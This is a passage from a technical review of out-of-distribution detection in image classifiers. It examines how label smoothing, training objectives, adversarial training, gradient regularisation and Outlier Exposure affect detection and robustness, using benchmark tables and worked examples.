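They prove that such a difference lowers AUROC. Let $s_i$ and $s_o$ be the top logits of an ID and an OOD image, both positive, and let $r_i$ and $r_o$ be the fractions by which they shrink. The ID image still ranks at least as high after the change if

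$$s_i(1-r_i) \ge s_o(1-r_o)$$

Suppose ID logits shrink by 40% and OOD logits by 20%. An ID image at 10 falls to 6, and an OOD image at 8 falls to 6.4, so their order reverses. The ID image keeps its place only if the OOD logit was originally at least 25% lower than its own. In general, this required gap is

$$\frac{r_i-r_o}{1-r_o}$$

The more uneven the shrinkage is, the more pairs swap order. The proof assumes this unevenness. A separate result uses essentially the same gradient argument as Xia and colleagues to show why the two techniques limit the largest logit during training. It doesn't explain why the largest logit should shrink less for unseen OOD images, so that claim is still supported only by measurements.

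Because the features seemed largely intact, Xiong and colleagues propose a simple repair, AugDelete, which freezes the features and retrains only the final layer, without label smoothing or Mixup. They report that it improves detection on various pretrained networks while keeping accuracy high. If AugDelete can undo most of the harm, the network still had the information needed to recognise unfamiliar images, but its final layer used that information poorly.

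This account places the damage later in the network than Krumpl and colleagues do. The two accounts are compatible if compression changes the size and sparsity of the features but mostly preserves which images are close together. Nearest-neighbour scores could then still work even though scores tuned to ordinary activations would fail.

### Training objectives and their usual scores

Regularisers usually modify cross-entropy, the standard classification loss. *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification* (Genç, Özdemir and Akbaş, 2026) compares cross-entropy with three alternatives. Prototype loss pulls each image's features towards a learned reference point for its class. Triplet loss takes three images at a time and trains the network to place two of the same class closer together than two of different classes. Average-precision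 loss trains the network to rank images of a class above images of other classes.

All the networks were ResNet-18s, with five training runs per objective. A selection of the results, in per cent:

| Trained on | Objective | Accuracy | Near-OOD AUROC | Far-OOD AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Cross-entropy | 95.0 | 88.2 | 91.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Triplet | 93.6 | 88.9 | 92.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | Cross-entropy | 77.1 | 80.9 | 80.5 |
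| CIFAR-100 | Prototype | 78.2 | 80.0 | 79.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | Triplet | 69.0 | 77.0 | 80.5 |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | Cross-entropy | 86.7 | 83.5 | 91.2 |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | Prototype | 86.1 | 80.8 | 89.7 |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | Average precision | 86.7 | 82.5 | 90.5 |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | Triplet | 68.1 | 74.4 | 84.7 |

Accuracy again does not reliably predict detection performance. On CIFAR-100, triplet loss was eight points less accurate than cross-entropy but equally good at detecting far-OOD images, and prototype loss was the most accurate but not the best at detection. On the ImageNet subset, triplet loss was 18 points less accurate than cross-entropy and clearly worse at detection. Genç and colleagues conclude that cross-entropy is the most reliable choice overall.

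Genç and colleagues paired each training objective with a score that suits its output. Triplet networks used the distance to the nearest training image, average-precision networks used softmax entropy, and the other two used either entropy or maximum softmax probability (MSP), whichever did better on validation data. They say that they compared these pairings and did not isolate the effect of the objective.

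The score for prototype loss may have put it at a disadvantage. It converts the squared distance $D_k$ to each class's prototype into a probability:

$$p_k = \frac{\exp(-\tau D_k)}{\sum_j \exp(-\tau D_j)}$$

With two classes and $\tau = 0.1$, the value used in all the prototype experiments, an image at squared distances of 10 and 50 gets a top probability of 98%. An image at 510 and 550 gets the same probability, because only the difference between the distances matters. Neither MSP nor entropy can therefore show that the second image is far from both classes. The distance to the nearest prototype would separate the two images, so these results are only weak evidence about whether prototype training produces good features for detection.

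### Vision transformers

ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, which processes an image with small local filters. Vision transformers divide the image into patches and relate the patches to one another. In an appendix, Krumpl and colleagues applied the same 21 scores to four transformers of the same size, all trained only on ImageNet but with different methods.

The transformers were more accurate than the ResNets but no better at detecting OOD images. Nearest-neighbour distance, Gram matrices and a variant of Mahalanobis distance again held up fairly well, while scores that edit activations got much worse. Krumpl and colleagues take this as support for the idea that researchers have unintentionally tuned many scores to convolutional networks.

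Four networks are too few to repeat the analysis of variance or to separate the effects of individual regularisers. The main study also covers only one training set and one trained network for each recipe, except for a few recipes trained at different lengths or strengths. It remains untested whether the interaction is equally strong for other transformers, smaller sets of classes or data other than images. For strongly regularised networks, Krumpl and colleagues recommend using distance or statistics scores, or testing several scores on the network itself.

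## Whether adversarial robustness carries over to detection

Krumpl and colleagues compared 56 networks, 15 of them adversarially trained. Adversarial training is the most direct way to make a network rely on robust features as Ilyas and colleagues formally define them. The networks with mild adversarial training detected unfamiliar inputs about as well as an ordinary network, and those with strong adversarial training did much worse. If robust features make unfamiliar inputs stand out, both groups should have done better than the ordinary network.

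### The min-max objective

Adversarial training chooses the weights $\theta$ that minimise the average loss on the worst permitted version of each training image:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

The budget $\varepsilon$ limits the size of the perturbation $\delta$. An L2 budget limits its Euclidean length, and an L∞ budget limits the change to any single pixel value. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If the values run from 0 to 1, an L2 budget of 3 allows a change of about 0.008 to every value, or larger changes to fewer values. An L∞ budget of 4/255 allows a change of about 0.016 to every value.

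Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so training approximates it with projected gradient descent:

1. Start from the training image.
2. Change the pixels by a small step in the direction that increases the loss.
3. If the total change exceeds the budget, shrink it back to the limit.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times, then train on the result with the original label.

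A linear classifier with two classes shows how the budget affects the outputs. Suppose a correctly classified image lies at distance $d$ from the decision boundary, and $w$ is the weight vector. The worst L2 perturbation moves the image a distance $\varepsilon$ towards the boundary, so the adversarial loss is

$$\log\big(1 + \exp(-\lVert w\rVert (d - \varepsilon))\big)$$

With no budget, longer weight vectors always reduce this loss. With a budget of 3, longer vectors still reduce the loss for an image at distance 5 but increase it for an image at distance 2. Adversarial training therefore discourages large weights and the large gaps between logits that they produce. This fits Krumpl and colleagues' observation that adversarial training compresses those gaps. As with label smoothing, though, compression harms detection only if it changes the order of the scores.

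### Detection at increasing budgets

The table gives accuracy, AUROC and FPR95 as percentages for all 15 networks. AUROC and FPR95 are averaged over the 21 scores and eight OOD sets. L∞ budgets are in units of 1/255.

| Norm | Budget | Accuracy | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 0 | 75.9 | 88.9 | 42.3 |
| L2 | 0.01 | 75.7 | 88.5 | 44.4 |
| L2 | 0.03 | 75.9 | 88.4 | 45.0 |
| L2 | 0.05 | 75.6 | 88.9 | 43.0 |
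| L2 | 0.1 | 74.9 | 88.5 | 44.5 |
| L2 | 0.25 | 74.2 | 87.9 | 47.0 |
| L2 | 0.5 | 73.2 | 87.5 | 48.1 |
| L2 | 1 | 70.5 | 86.0 | 51.6 |
| L2 | 3 | 62.9 | 79.9 | 65.7 |
| L2 | 5 | 56.2 | 74.5 | 71.3 |
| L∞ | 0.5 | 73.8 | 87.3 | 48.4 |
| L∞ | 1 | 72.1 | 85.9 | 53.0 |
| L∞ | 2 | 69.1 | 83.4 | 59.0 |
| L∞ | 4 | 63.9 | 80.3 | 65.5 |
| L∞ | 8 | 54.6 | 70.6 | 73.2 |

L2 budgets up to 0.1 change AUROC by at most about half a point, with no clear trend. Above 0.1, every increase in the budget lowers both accuracy and AUROC. None of these networks beats the ordinary baseline's AUROC of 89.1%, and the one with the largest L∞ budget has the lowest AUROC of all 56 networks.

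Someone monitoring only calibration would have missed the start of this decline. As the L2 budget rose from 0 to 0.5, calibration error improved from 3.5% to 1.6% while AUROC fell slightly. At a budget of 5, calibration error had risen to 12.7%.

The decline also depends on the detection score. Krumpl and colleagues found that, among networks no more accurate than the baseline, AUROC rose steeply with accuracy for confidence scores such as MSP but only modestly for nearest-neighbour distance. Most of these networks are adversarially trained, so strong adversarial training probably damages the outputs more than the distances between features.

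Across all 56 networks, AUROC varied least on the near-OOD sets and more on digits, clothing and synthetic images. This is only weak evidence against the idea that a network that learns to ignore small changes loses the fine details that distinguish a new class from a trained one. Such a loss should harm near-OOD detection most, but near-OOD AUROC is low to begin with and has less room to fall.

### Lower accuracy as an explanation

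Accuracy falls along with AUROC, so the networks may detect worse simply because they classify worse. We can estimate part of this effect from the ten-point gap in AUROC between correctly classified and misclassified ID images. Accuracy falls by 20 points between L2 budgets of 0 and 5. If detection stayed the same within each group, the extra mistakes would lower AUROC by about two points, but it falls by more than 14.

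Krumpl and colleagues also found that AUROC rose with accuracy over this range even when they counted only correctly classified ID images, so extra mistakes can't explain most of the decline. A weaker classifier may have poorer features even for images it classifies correctly.

To separate the effects of robustness and accuracy, researchers could compare networks that are equally accurate but differ in robustness. For example, they could train ordinary networks on few enough images to match the accuracy of each adversarially trained network. Some of Krumpl and colleagues' networks happen to have similar accuracy, although they didn't design their study for this comparison. The table below includes MoCo v3, which first learns features without labels.

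| Training | Accuracy | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, L2 budget 0.1 | 74.9 | 88.5 | 44.5 |
| MoCo v3, 1,000 epochs | 74.6 | 85.6 | 49.8 |
| Adversarial, L∞ budget 2/255 | 69.1 | 83.4 | 59.0 |
| MoCo v3, 100 epochs | 69.0 | 84.1 | 50.3 |
| Adversarial, L2 budget 3 | 62.9 | 79.9 | 65.7 |
| Stylised images only | 60.2 | 84.7 | 47.2 |

The mildly trained adversarial network detects outliers better than the network it is matched with. In the pair with about 69% accuracy, the AUROCs are similar, but the adversarial network accepts more outliers at the 95% threshold. The adversarial network trained with an L2 budget of 3 is more accurate than the one trained on stylised images, but its AUROC is five points lower and its FPR95 is 18 points higher. The stylised network detects outliers better even though the ID test images are ordinary photographs, which look different from its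 training data.

These comparisons suggest that strong adversarial training harms detection more than the loss of accuracy alone would. The comparisons are rough, because each row represents a single network and the matched networks differ in much more than robustness.

### Adversarial training on CIFAR-100

Chun and colleagues included two adversarial methods in their comparison of regularisers. They created the attacks with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step:

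$$\delta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

The attack moves every pixel value up or down by 0.031 ($\varepsilon = 8/255$), whichever increases the loss. Training used equal numbers of clean and attacked images. Adversarial logit pairing also penalises differences between the logits for the clean and attacked versions of an image. The table shows error rates in per cent, with MSP as the detection score.

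| Training | Clean images | FGSM attack | Corrupted images | OOD detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 16.45 | 84.20 | 45.11 | 18.05 |
| Adversarial logit pairing | 24.75 | 51.32 | 50.04 | 21.57 |
| Adversarial training | 26.85 | 51.80 | 51.85 | 28.06 |
| No random cropping or flipping | 21.83 | 90.63 | 48.71 | 26.91 |
| Mixup + ShakeDrop + label smoothing | 14.79 | 56.32 | 40.32 | 18.54 |

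Both adversarial methods greatly reduced the error under attack but made detection worse. They were almost equally robust, yet their detection errors differed by more than six points, so robustness to this attack doesn't determine how well a network detects outliers.

Lower accuracy could again be responsible. The network trained without random cropping and flipping, which had no adversarial training, was more accurate than the one with logit pairing, but its detection error was five points higher. A network can therefore become a poor detector just by generalising less well. The adversarial networks also used label smoothing and a different optimiser from the baseline, which makes it harder to identify the cause.

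The combination of Mixup, ShakeDrop and label smoothing resisted the FGSM attack nearly as well as the adversarial methods, with better accuracy than the baseline and almost the same detection error. FGSM is a weak attack because it takes only one step, so this result is limited evidence that a model can become robust without losing accuracy or detection performance. Chun and colleagues caution that their regularisers provide no provable defence, and stronger attacks might still succeed.

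Adversarial robustness didn't carry over to image corruption in general either. Logit pairing reduced the error on noisy images from 74.6% to 69.9%, but increased it on images with blur, weather effects or digital distortions such as compression.

### Robust features and robust detectors

All the detection results above use unaltered test images. They show whether a network with robust features notices an ordinary unfamiliar image, but not whether an attacker can fool the detector. A robust detector gives the same verdict after any small perturbation. With a score $S$ and threshold $\lambda$, it must satisfy

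$$\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon} S(x_{\text{ID}}+\delta) \ge \lambda \qquad\text{and}\qquad \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon} S(x_{\text{OOD}}+\delta) < \lambda$$

A robust classifier doesn't guarantee a robust detector. Suppose a detector accepts images with a maximum softmax probability (MSP) of at least 0.8, and an attack lowers the MSP of a dog photograph from 0.95 to 0.60. The classifier still predicts "dog", but the detector now rejects the photograph. An attacker might also raise the score of an outlier until the detector accepts it. Standard adversarial training doesn't directly address this second attack because it uses no outliers.

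*Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2025), a paper about finding networks with hidden backdoors, cites earlier studies which found that small perturbations could make adversarially trained classifiers mistake familiar images for anomalies and vice versa.

*HALO* (2025) uses an artificial two-dimensional dataset to argue that adversarial training of the classifier isn't enough to make detection robust. The dataset has two ID classes in central squares and outliers in two squares towards opposite corners. The squares are far enough apart for a network to classify and detect every point correctly under any permitted attack, so any failure must come from training. *HALO* concludes that training has to include attacks on both ID images and outliers. The toy example can't show how much this matters for photographs.

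A detector can be robust without detecting well. A detector that gives every image the same score is immune to attack, but its AUROC is 50%. Researchers therefore need to measure detection on both clean and attacked images.

### Penalising the slope of the score

Instead of making the classifier robust, Sharifi, Entesari and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient-Regularized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, regularise the detection score itself. Their method, GReg, uses the energy score, $S(x) = \log\sum_k \exp(z_k)$. It trains on ID images and a set of auxiliary outliers with the loss

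$$\hat L = L + \lambda_1 L_{\text{level}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{slope}}$$

The level term comes from earlier work by Liu and colleagues. It penalises ID images that score below a margin $m_{\text{in}}$ and outliers that score above a margin $m_{\text{out}}$. The slope term, which is new, applies only to images that already score well:

$$L_{\text{slope}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}\big[\mathbb{1}_{S(x)\ge m_{\text{in}}}\lVert\nabla_x S(x)\rVert\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}}\big[\mathbb{1}_{S(x)\le m_{\text{out}}}\lVert\nabla_x S(x)\rVert\big]$$

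The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals one if its condition holds and zero otherwise. If an outlier already has a low score, a flat slope means that similar images should also score low. The penalty excludes outliers with high scores because a flat slope would preserve the mistake.

Yang, Akhtar and colleagues penalise the same gradient in density smoothing, but GReg also trains outliers to have lower scores.

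Sharifi and colleagues justify the penalty with a simple bound. Suppose an ID image scores above the threshold $\lambda$, and the score changes by at most $K$ per unit of distance around that image. No perturbation shorter than

$$\frac{S(x)-\lambda}{K}$$

can make the detector reject it, provided the perturbed image stays in the region where the limit $K$ holds. If the score is 4 above the threshold and $K = 2$, the safe distance is 2. Halving $K$ doubles it to 4.

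Training penalises only the slope at the image itself, as a proxy for $K$. In a network of piecewise-linear units, the features and logits are linear in some region around the image, but that region may be smaller than an attacker's perturbation. The benchmarks also use unattacked images, so they measure ordinary detection and not the robustness that the bound describes.

### GReg's results and ablations

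For the ImageNet experiment, Sharifi and colleagues chose ten random classes as the ID data and used the other 990 as auxiliary outliers. They also tested GReg+, which selects outliers for each training batch as follows:

1. Group the outliers into clusters by their normalised features, with as many clusters as there are ID images in the batch.
2. From each cluster, take the outlier that looks most familiar by energy score, for the level term.
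3. Also take the one that looks least familiar, for the slope term.

The results, averaged over four OOD sets and in per cent, include LINe, a post-hoc method that uses only a network's most important units:

| Method | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Energy score, no outlier training | 56.6 | 87.6 |
| LINe | 39.5 | 91.3 |
| Level term only | 45.2 | 88.6 |
| GReg (level and slope) | 47.3 | 90.1 |
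| GReg+ (with selected outliers) | 35.1 | 92.1 |

GReg+ improved FPR95 by about four points over LINe, the best earlier method on that measure. Adding the slope penalty without the selection method raised AUROC by 1.5 points but made FPR95 two points worse. The large improvement in FPR95 appeared only with selected outliers.

The penalty helped more on CIFAR. With a DenseNet, a type of convolutional network, it reduced FPR95 from 11.3% to 7.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 64.4% to 56.3% on CIFAR-100. It also reduced the FPR95 of POEM, another method that trains on selected outliers, from 59.3% to 47.9% on CIFAR-100. These results compare existing methods with and without the penalty, so they are good evidence that a smoother score can improve detection.

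Much of this benefit disappears when GReg+ chooses the outliers. On CIFAR-100, FPR95 with its selection method was 31.8% without the slope penalty and 30.6% with it. The number of clusters also needs careful tuning. With 16 instead of 64, FPR95 was 59.0%, worse than GReg without clustering. On CIFAR-10, every number tested made detection worse.

Like adversarial training, these methods reduce accuracy, but they also improve detection. On CIFAR-10, a Wide ResNet's accuracy fell from 94.8% to 88.2% with the level term and recovered to 89.6% when the slope penalty was added. Its FPR95 with the energy score fell from 33.4% to 13.1% and then to 8.0%. Lower accuracy therefore doesn't always mean worse detection, at least when training includes outliers.

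## Whether robust features and good detection are the same thing

In the experiments so far, robustness often improved while detection got worse, or the reverse. Mixup made a CIFAR-100 network more robust to corruption but worse at detection, CutMix did the opposite, and large perturbation budgets in adversarial training made detection worse. These results could be specific to the methods used. Whether the two properties can differ in principle depends on what each one requires of a feature.

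### The identity claim and its denial

The identity claim is that a network's features are good for detection exactly to the extent that they are robust. This implies that training improves detection whenever it makes the features more robust, and only if it makes them more robust. Researchers seldom put the claim this strongly, but the argument from spurious cues depends on the first implication, that more robust features improve detection.

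People who deny the claim point out that a robust feature must keep its value when an image changes but its class does not, as with a new background or a little blur. For detection, though, a feature must change its value when the image shows something outside the trained classes. The same features can do both only if the changes they ignore are never the ones that distinguish an outlier.

An ideal network would meet this condition, since turning a dog into a bear changes the class. But a network trained only to separate dogs from trucks can ignore that change without becoming less accurate at its task. Feature collapse can therefore occur even in a network that passes every robustness test on its trained classes.

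### A two-feature example

Suppose a network describes each photograph with two independent features, one for the object's class and one for the background. Among familiar images, both have mean 0 and variance 1. Outliers have the same variance, but their mean is shifted by 3 in one of the features. In that feature, the difference between a random outlier and a random familiar image has mean 3 and variance 2, so a score that uses it ranks the pair correctly with probability

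$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{3}{\sqrt{2}}\right) \approx 0.98$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. Now suppose that the shift is in the background and training has removed the background feature. The remaining feature has the same distribution for outliers and familiar images, so the AUROC is 50%.

Removing the background helps detect an outlier shifted in the class feature. A distance score that sums the squares of both features with equal weight has an AUROC of 94.7%, compared with 96.7% when it uses the class feature alone. But removing the background also lowers AUROC by about 45 points for outliers shifted in the background.

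Keeping the background also causes false alarms when a familiar object appears in a new setting. If the detector accepts the 95% of familiar images with the lowest background values, its threshold is 1.645. It then wrongly rejects 91% of dog photographs in a setting that shifts the background by 3, and it rejects outliers with the same shift equally often.

No score based only on the two features can separate these dogs from these outliers, because both groups have the same values. The network would need a third feature, such as ear shape, but it can learn to tell dogs from trucks without one.

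### Relying on a cue and recording it

In the example, the background helps because the score treats an unusual value as a sign that the input is out-of-distribution. But classifiers often use the background as evidence for a class. *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2021) illustrates this with a network that predicts "waterbird" from a water background. It defines spurious outliers as images that contain such an environmental cue but nothing from a trained class, like a picture of water with no bird.

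The paper varied how strongly the cue and the label were correlated in training. Stronger correlation made detection much worse, both for outliers that shared the cue and for those that didn't. The paper also identified detection methods that were less affected, with FPR95 up to 46.73% lower on outliers without the cue.

This partly supports the claim that robust features and good detection are the same thing, since detection was worse when networks relied on a non-robust cue. The result for outliers without the cue is more surprising, because the argument from spurious cues applies only to outliers that have the cue. Perhaps a network that can classify birds by the presence of water learns less about what birds look like, and so has fewer features that could respond to a new object.

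A network can stop relying on a cue such as the background in two ways. It can keep the background in its features but stop counting it towards any class, or it can erase the background from its features. Either change removes the false confidence, but only the first leaves background information that a feature-distance score could use. Accuracy on waterbirds photographed over land doesn't show which change occurred, so this kind of robustness test doesn't establish whether detection will improve.

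### The familiarity hypothesis

Dietterich and Guyer (2022), in *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, propose that the maximum logit works as a detection score mainly because outliers lack familiar features, not because the network detects new ones. Many features respond to a pattern, such as a wheel or a wing, and add to the logit of a class that has it. An object from a new class activates fewer of these features, so its largest logit is lower.

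In a network trained on six CIFAR-10 classes, images from those classes activated about ten features above a level of 1, while images from the other four classes activated about six. To check that the missing features described the object and not its surroundings, Dietterich and Guyer trained a network on eight classes of everyday objects and tested it on seven others. They used images with a known outline for each object and blurred everything inside it, so any feature that weakened must have depended on the object.

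They then compared each outlier's feature activations with the averages for familiar images. For the outlier with the lowest maximum logit, weaker responses from object features that normally support the class reduced the logit by 6.2. Features that are normally inactive when the object is present, and that lower the class's logit when active, reduced it by another 1.1. All other object features together accounted for less than 0.2. Across the 857 outliers, the supporting features explained nearly all the variation in the score.

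Some of the outliers that the score missed activated the supporting features more strongly than an average familiar image did. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) uses the term "familiarity trap" for this kind of mistake, in which a network confidently confuses a new category with a very similar one it was trained on.

Dietterich and Guyer tested three predictions:

- **The maximum logit should beat Mahalanobis distance**, which doesn't select the features relevant to each class. With six CIFAR-10 classes as the training set, the AUROCs were 88.3% and 59.7%.
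- **Hiding a familiar object should cause false alarms.** When they blurred the familiar objects, AUROC fell from 67.1% to 54.0%.
- **Training on extra classes should help by providing more informative features.** Adding 80 classes to a network with ten known CIFAR-100 classes raised AUROC from 75.7% to 88.6%, although the score ignored the logits of the extra classes.

The first result is weak evidence, because Mahalanobis distance often does badly for other reasons, and nearest-neighbour distance beat the output scores on CIFAR-10 in the OpenOOD benchmark. The third could also be explained by the network learning features that respond to novelty, since some of the 80 extra classes probably resemble the unknown ones. However, Dietterich and Guyer found that unknown images still activated fewer features than known ones. The blurring experiments are better evidence because they manipulate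 the object directly.

If the hypothesis is right, robustness mainly helps with familiar images. A feature that still responds to a dog under blur or behind a fence keeps the dog's score high and prevents a false alarm. The feature helps with outliers only if they don't activate it, which depends on how specific it is. "Has fur and four legs" is robust but not specific. Dietterich and Guyer likewise conclude that better detection needs more specific object features that new classes don't activate.

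A score based on missing features can also fail to detect an unfamiliar object when a familiar one is present, and robustness can't fix this. If a photograph contains a familiar dog next to an unfamiliar machine, the dog activates all the usual features and the machine goes undetected.

### Features that a classifier never learns

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, attribute the problem to using ordinary classifiers for detection at all. A feature-distance score measures whether an input's features are far from the training features, and a confidence score measures whether the network's prediction among the trained classes is uncertain. An input from a different distribution may meet neither condition.

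A ResNet-18 trained on three CIFAR-10 classes (airplanes, cats and trucks) reached 95% accuracy, but its features for dogs overlapped almost entirely with those for cats. Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of only 53.7%.

To estimate how much information is missing from larger networks, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier to separate ImageNet features from outlier features. This "oracle" has a large advantage over a real detector, which has no outliers to learn from, but it still couldn't fully separate ImageNet from ImageNet-OOD, a set of images from new classes. With the largest network tested, a version of DINOv2 pretrained on internet-scale data, the oracle's AUROC was more than five points short of perfect. Li and colleagues call the shortfall irreducible, which is too strong, because a linear classifier can miss differences that a curved boundary would capture.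 However, the result shows that the difference is hard to find even with examples of the outliers.

Some of the error also comes from features that are present but irrelevant. When Li and colleagues restricted Mahalanobis distance to the directions that best revealed a given set of outliers, AUROC rose by more than ten points on average. But the best directions differed between outlier sets. For one vision transformer, the 32 directions chosen for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on textures and iNaturalist.

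The two-feature example shows why irrelevant features matter so much. With 512 independent features, as many as a ResNet-18 has, and an outlier shifted by 3 in just one of them, a distance score over all 512 has an AUROC of about 58%. A score based only on the shifted feature would still reach 98%. Removing irrelevant features would therefore help a great deal, as the identity claim suggests. But which features are irrelevant depends on the outliers, and a robustness test uses only the trained classes.

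Confidence scores have a different weakness. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so a network may be unsure of the label even though the image is familiar. The AUROC for separating these photographs from ImageNet-OOD was only about 60%. Networks were also so confident about unfamiliar images of striped textures that every confidence score tested performed at about chance level.

Li and colleagues also tested BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Detectors using confidence scores accepted at least 95% of the examples from SNLI, a dataset of sentences based on image captions, which is no better than guessing. However, SNLI uses the same three labels as the training data, so this is a covariate shift, and a detector that should tolerate such shifts would be right to accept those examples.

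### How far the criticism reaches

Li and colleagues conclude that detection with supervised classifiers is misspecified and has no easy fix. One answer is that every detector has this problem to some degree. In *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) prove that no method can guarantee better-than-chance performance without assumptions about which outliers matter. Intuitively, someone could choose outliers that any given score ranks as familiar. The cats-and-dogs experiment is therefore a reason to state which outliers a detector is meant for, but not a reason to give up on classifiers in particular.

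A score can also be useful without measuring exactly the right thing. Krumpl and colleagues found that all 21 of their scores separated even misclassified ImageNet photographs from outliers better than chance. Li and colleagues accept that such scores sometimes do reasonably well on benchmarks.

Their criticism does more damage to the claim that robust features and good detection are the same thing than to detection in general. If a network never learns what distinguishes a dog from a cat, making its existing features more robust won't add the missing one. Adding training classes might, as in Dietterich and Guyer's experiment. A detector also has to pick out the useful information once it is there. The features from Harun and colleagues' encoder, for example, transferred better to new classes than the projector's but were worse at detecting outliers.

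Adding an "anything else" class and training it on outliers does not ensure that a network will detect other kinds of outlier. Li and colleagues tried this with a network that had to recognise keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as the outlier examples. It recognised bottles and cans as outliers, but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than like cups. The network had learned what the outlier examples looked like, but other outliers could still look more like one of the original classes.

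### Outlier Exposure and accuracy on altered images

Better detection does not always bring robustness with it, as it would if the two were the same thing. Outlier Exposure is a good test because it improves detection so much. When Li and colleagues applied it to a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, detection improved on most sets of new classes, though not on handwritten digits. However, accuracy on altered images of the trained classes fell by more than 10%.

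*The Best of Both Worlds* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2024) reports the same pattern in several methods that train on outliers. The table gives the results in per cent, including those for DUL, the paper's own method. "Energy" means fine-tuning the network to give outliers a higher energy $E(x)$, and therefore a lower detection score $-E(x)$, than familiar images. The noisy images are test images with added Gaussian noise. The baseline uses MSP without outlier training.

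| Trained on | Method | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, noisy | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Baseline | 96.1 | 87.4 | 42.0 | 89.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Outlier Exposure | 96.0 | 72.6 | 6.6 | 98.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | Energy | 96.1 | 79.0 | 3.6 | 98.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | DUL | 96.0 | 88.0 | 5.9 | 98.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | Baseline | 81.0 | 56.0 | 74.6 | 80.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | Outlier Exposure | 80.2 | 45.5 | 22.3 | 95.3 |
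| CIFAR-100 | Energy | 80.5 | 48.1 | 13.5 | 96.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | DUL | 81.3 | 56.3 | 12.5 | 95.2 |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | Baseline | 85.2 | 74.8 | 58.2 | 87.0 |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | Outlier Exposure | 84.9 | 74.8 | 53.6 | 89.1 |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | Energy | 84.1 | 73.3 | 59.7 | 87.5 |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | DUL | 85.7 | 75.6 | 49.1 | 89.3 |

On CIFAR-10, Outlier Exposure cut FPR95 from 42.0% to 6.6% but lowered accuracy on noisy images by almost 15 points. Accuracy on clean images hardly changed, so tests on clean images alone would not have revealed the drop. The size of the drop depends on the outliers used in training. With a different set, TIN-597, accuracy on noisy images was 80.5% instead of 72.6%.

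The conflict almost disappears on the ImageNet subset, where Outlier Exposure barely changed accuracy on noisy images. But it also improved detection much less there, so this isn't clear evidence that detection can improve greatly without reducing that accuracy.

Zhang, Feng and colleagues also varied the weight of the outlier term on CIFAR-10. For Outlier Exposure, the smallest weight reduced FPR95 from 35.2% to 8.4% and raised the error on noisy images from 9.6% to 13.6%. A weight a thousand times larger reduced FPR95 only a little further, to 5.6%, but raised the error to 18.5%. For energy training, the smallest weight reduced FPR95 from 20.6% to 14.7% with no loss of accuracy. Much of the increase in error may therefore come from giving the outlier term more weight than necessary. The error rates don't match those in the main comparison, although the paper describes the settings as the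 same.

### The theoretical argument for a dilemma

If a network can't tell a snowy dog from an outlier, training it to be unsure about outliers will make it unsure about snowy dogs. Zhang, Feng and colleagues turn this idea into a bound. Let $L_{\text{shift}}$ be the average cross-entropy loss on covariate-shifted images, and let $H(u, p_{\text{OOD}})$ be the Outlier Exposure loss, which compares the output for an outlier with the uniform distribution $u$ over $K$ classes. Then

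$$L_{\text{shift}} \;\ge\; C - \sqrt{2\big(\mathbb{E}[H(u,p_{\text{OOD}})] - \log K\big)} - 2d$$

$C$ is a constant that depends on the data and the type of network, and $d$ measures how differently networks of that type can behave on shifted images and on outliers. The Outlier Exposure loss can't go below $\log K$, the value it takes when the network gives every class equal probability on every outlier. If the loss is 2 above that minimum, the square root equals 2. Reducing the excess to 0.5 reduces the square root to 1, so the lower limit on $L_{\text{shift}}$ rises by 1.

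The bound forces a trade-off only if $d$ is small. A network that can easily distinguish a noisy photograph of a cat from a photograph of a new object has a large $d$, so the bound implies no trade-off for it. Zhang, Feng and colleagues argue that $d$ is limited in practice because outliers are so diverse that some closely resemble familiar images.

The bound also applies to the loss, not the error rate. If a ten-class network gives the correct class 19% and every other class 9%, its prediction is right although its loss is high. The theory therefore explains why confidence should fall on altered images, but the experiments are needed to establish the drop in accuracy.

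### Separating two kinds of uncertainty

DUL (Decoupled Uncertainty Learning) tries to avoid the dilemma by marking outliers without making the class prediction less certain. The network's outputs set the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over sets of class probabilities. With two classes, the parameters (90, 10) and (9, 1) both predict 90% for the first class, but the second distribution is about three times as spread out. This spread, or distributional uncertainty, can serve as a detection score while the prediction stays the same.

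Starting from a trained classifier, DUL fine-tunes it with a loss that in simplified form is

$$\hat L = L + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{out}}\big[\max(0,\; h_0 + m - h)\big] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{out}}\big[\mathrm{KL}(p \,\Vert\, p_0)\big]$$

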